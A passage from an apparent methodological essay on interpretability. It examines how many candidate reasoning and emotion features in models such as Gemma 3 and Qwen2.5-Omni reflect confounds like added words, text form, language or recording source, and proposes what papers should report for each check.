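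A feature that responds to added words may still respond to other aspects of the text. Ma and colleagues published activations as well as classifications for one layer of Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. Adding the words to web text raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, nearly all the way to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, only 36% of the way to the 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features probably dominate the mean, so the words may account for much less of a typical candidate's response than the mean suggests.

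Ma and colleagues also used Gemini to test 248 of the candidates that had not responded to added words, and judged none of them to be a genuine reasoning feature. This result depends heavily on how strict the test was. Gemini had up to ten rounds, each with five attempts to activate the feature without reasoning and five to paraphrase reasoning without activating it. Text without reasoning had to push the feature above half its maximum, and the search ended after three successes of each kind. If a feature responded wrongly to only one in ten of the texts without reasoning, Gemini would still find three such texts within 50 attempts 89% of the time. An anger feature that worked well in ordinary use could easily fail a test this strict. The result therefore shows that no candidate was close to perfect, but some could still be useful.

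### The same content in a different form

A small exercise published on the forum LessWrong gives similar evidence. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, the third in a series of posts about text models, used 241 matched sets of texts. Each set expressed the same content in two or three forms, such as Python code and pseudocode. The post then identified "specialist" features in GPT-2 Small and the much larger Gemma 2 9B. These features respond much more to one topic in one form than to unrelated text.

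If specialists tracked the topic, the same ones should appear whatever the form. The author divided the number of specialists that two forms shared by the number that appeared for either form. This ratio, called the Jaccard similarity, averaged 0.15 for GPT-2 Small and 0.18 for Gemma. With ten specialists for each form, that would mean about three in common. In about a third of the 19 comparisons, the two forms shared none. The author concludes that specialists mostly respond to the form of the text (its syntax) rather than its meaning.

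This is minor evidence because the author reports moderate confidence and the topics were subjects such as maths and Python, not emotions. Three of the 19 comparisons were between Spanish, French and German phrases, which would be expected to have separate features. When the author compared all active features instead of only the specialists, texts on the same topic were much more alike than texts on different topics. The models do represent the topic, but searching for individual features that separate two sets of texts tends to find features for the form. Similarly, a search that compares angry letters with neutral ones might find features for complaint letters.

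### Emotion neurons in different languages

In the multilingual study of emotion in speech by Zhao and colleagues, the language-specific share of the variation among the top emotion neurons was 41% in MiniCPM-o-4.5, 48% in Kimi-Audio, 57% in Audio Flamingo 3 and 70% in Qwen2.5-Omni. These are shares of variation, so the 70% for Qwen2.5-Omni does not mean that 70% of its emotion neurons fail a confound check.

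Taking square roots converts these shares into response sizes. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the response in one language typically differs from the shared response by 1.5 times the shared response's size, and in MiniCPM-o-4.5 by 0.8 times. A neuron could therefore seem to respond strongly to anger on average but hardly respond to it in one of the languages.

Random variation explains little of this, because estimated noise made up only 13 to 22% of the unadjusted language-specific part, and subtracting it changed the shares by at most three percentage points. The recordings are a bigger problem, because each language came from a single collection. Zhao and colleagues found that the similarity between two languages' patterns depended at least as much on whether the speech was acted or natural as on how closely related the languages were. Separating the effects of language and recording would require at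 least one language with both an acted and a natural collection. Without one, 41–70% measures how much the response depends on language and recording together.

Another result from Zhao and colleagues is closer to a count of candidates. They also selected emotion neurons separately in each language, and for most pairs of languages the Jaccard similarity of the two sets was below 0.10. At 0.10, about 18% of the neurons selected in one language would also be selected in the other. That is far more than the 0.5% expected by chance, but more than four in five were not selected in the second language. This fraction overstates how many fail, because a neuron that misses the top 0.5% may still respond to the emotion more weakly.

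Neurons with a large language-specific part can also be useful. Zhao and colleagues selected neurons using all eight languages together, with a penalty for inconsistent scores, and these neurons also worked in French, German, Persian and Russian, which were not used in the selection. Switching off the neurons for one emotion lowered accuracy on that emotion by 8 to 19 points more, depending on the model, than switching off the neurons for other emotions.

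### What moves the rate

The failure rate depends on the search method as much as on the model, and the choice of recordings probably matters most. Ma and colleagues compared reasoning with general web text. The two differ in subject, layout and style, so features for any of these could reach the shortlist. Crossed recordings keep out features that respond only to words or only to a voice, so two researchers studying the same model could report very different failure rates if only one of them used such recordings.

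The choice of dataset also changes which features reach the shortlist. For the same layer of a Gemma 3 model, the top 100 candidates from the maths problems and the top 100 from the general questions shared only 11 to 32 features.

The selection score made less difference in the one comparison that Ma and colleagues published, at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. When they ranked features by Cohen's d, 90% of the candidates responded to added words. The rate was 95% when they ranked features by how well the activation separated the two kinds of text, and 96% when they ranked them by how much more often the feature fired on reasoning. These scores rank mostly the same features highly, so the similar rates are not surprising. Scores that rank very different features highly, such as the four for emotion neurons, could give more varied rates. With any score, candidates selected by chance also raise the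 failure rate.

The number of candidates that count as word-driven can vary greatly with the layer and the threshold. The table gives this number, out of 100 candidates, for several of the settings at three thresholds for the effect of the added words.

| Model and layer | Dataset | d at least 0.8 | d at least 0.5 | d at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 17 | Maths | 54 | 64 | 79 |
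| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Maths | 23 | 29 | 45 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 27 | Maths | 38 | 54 | 75 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | General | 33 | 41 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Maths | 63 | 72 | 90 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | General | 47 | 60 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Maths | 2 | 20 | 56 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General | 1 | 8 | 43 |

In Gemma 3 12B, the rate on the maths problems falls from 79% at layer 17 to 45% at layer 22, then rises to 75% at layer 27. In Gemma 3 4B, the rate is 89 or 90% at all three layers, so middle layers are not always safer. The number of text-linked features can also vary by layer in speech models, as it does in CosyVoice3.

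The threshold matters most for Gemma 2 2B, where the failure rate on the maths problems is 2% or 56%, depending on how strong a response counts as a failure. The published range of 45 to 90% uses the loosest threshold, d of at least 0.2, which is a small effect. If activations followed a bell curve, a text with added words would activate such a feature more strongly than an unaltered one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the words had no effect. At a d of 0.8, it would do so 71% of the time. With the strictest definition, the failure rate in the 14 main settings is 23 to 66%. Neither threshold is wrong, but readers can't interpret the percentage without knowing which one was used.

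### What a paper should publish

The most useful thing a paper on emotion features could publish is the number of features left after each check, starting with the size of the dictionary and the length of the shortlist. The table below uses invented numbers to show what this might look like for 100 candidate anger features.

| Check | Tested | Failed | Left | Would fail out of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
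| New sentences | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| New speakers | 60 | 15 | 45 | 35 |
| Loudness | 45 | 10 | 35 | 30 |
| Anger against happiness and surprise | 35 | 20 | 15 | 50 |

To fill in the last column, the researcher has to run every check on every candidate, including those that have already failed one. Otherwise, the speaker check would seem to remove only 15 features, because another 20 that depend on the speaker had already failed on new sentences. If the speaker check had come first, it would have removed 35. The order of the checks affects how many features each one removes, but not which 15 survive.

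The last column can also be used to count the candidates that fail both checks. In this example, 40 candidates failed the sentence check, 35 failed the speaker check and 55 failed at least one, so 40 + 35 − 55 = 20 failed both. This number could not be worked out from separate studies. If one paper found that 40% of its candidates failed on new sentences and another found that 35% failed on new speakers, the share failing both could be anywhere from 0 to 35%, even if the two lists were comparable.

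A paper should also report the recordings, the layer, the selection score and the threshold for each check. It should publish the size of each feature's response as well as whether the feature passed, so that other researchers can apply a stricter or looser threshold to the same results.

Running the same checks on features drawn at random from the dictionary would provide a baseline, as random directions did for Diwan and colleagues. Ma and colleagues did not publish a baseline for added words. They chose each feature's words because those words activated it, so many features unrelated to reasoning might also respond to their own words. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of the 45–90% is specific to the reasoning candidates.
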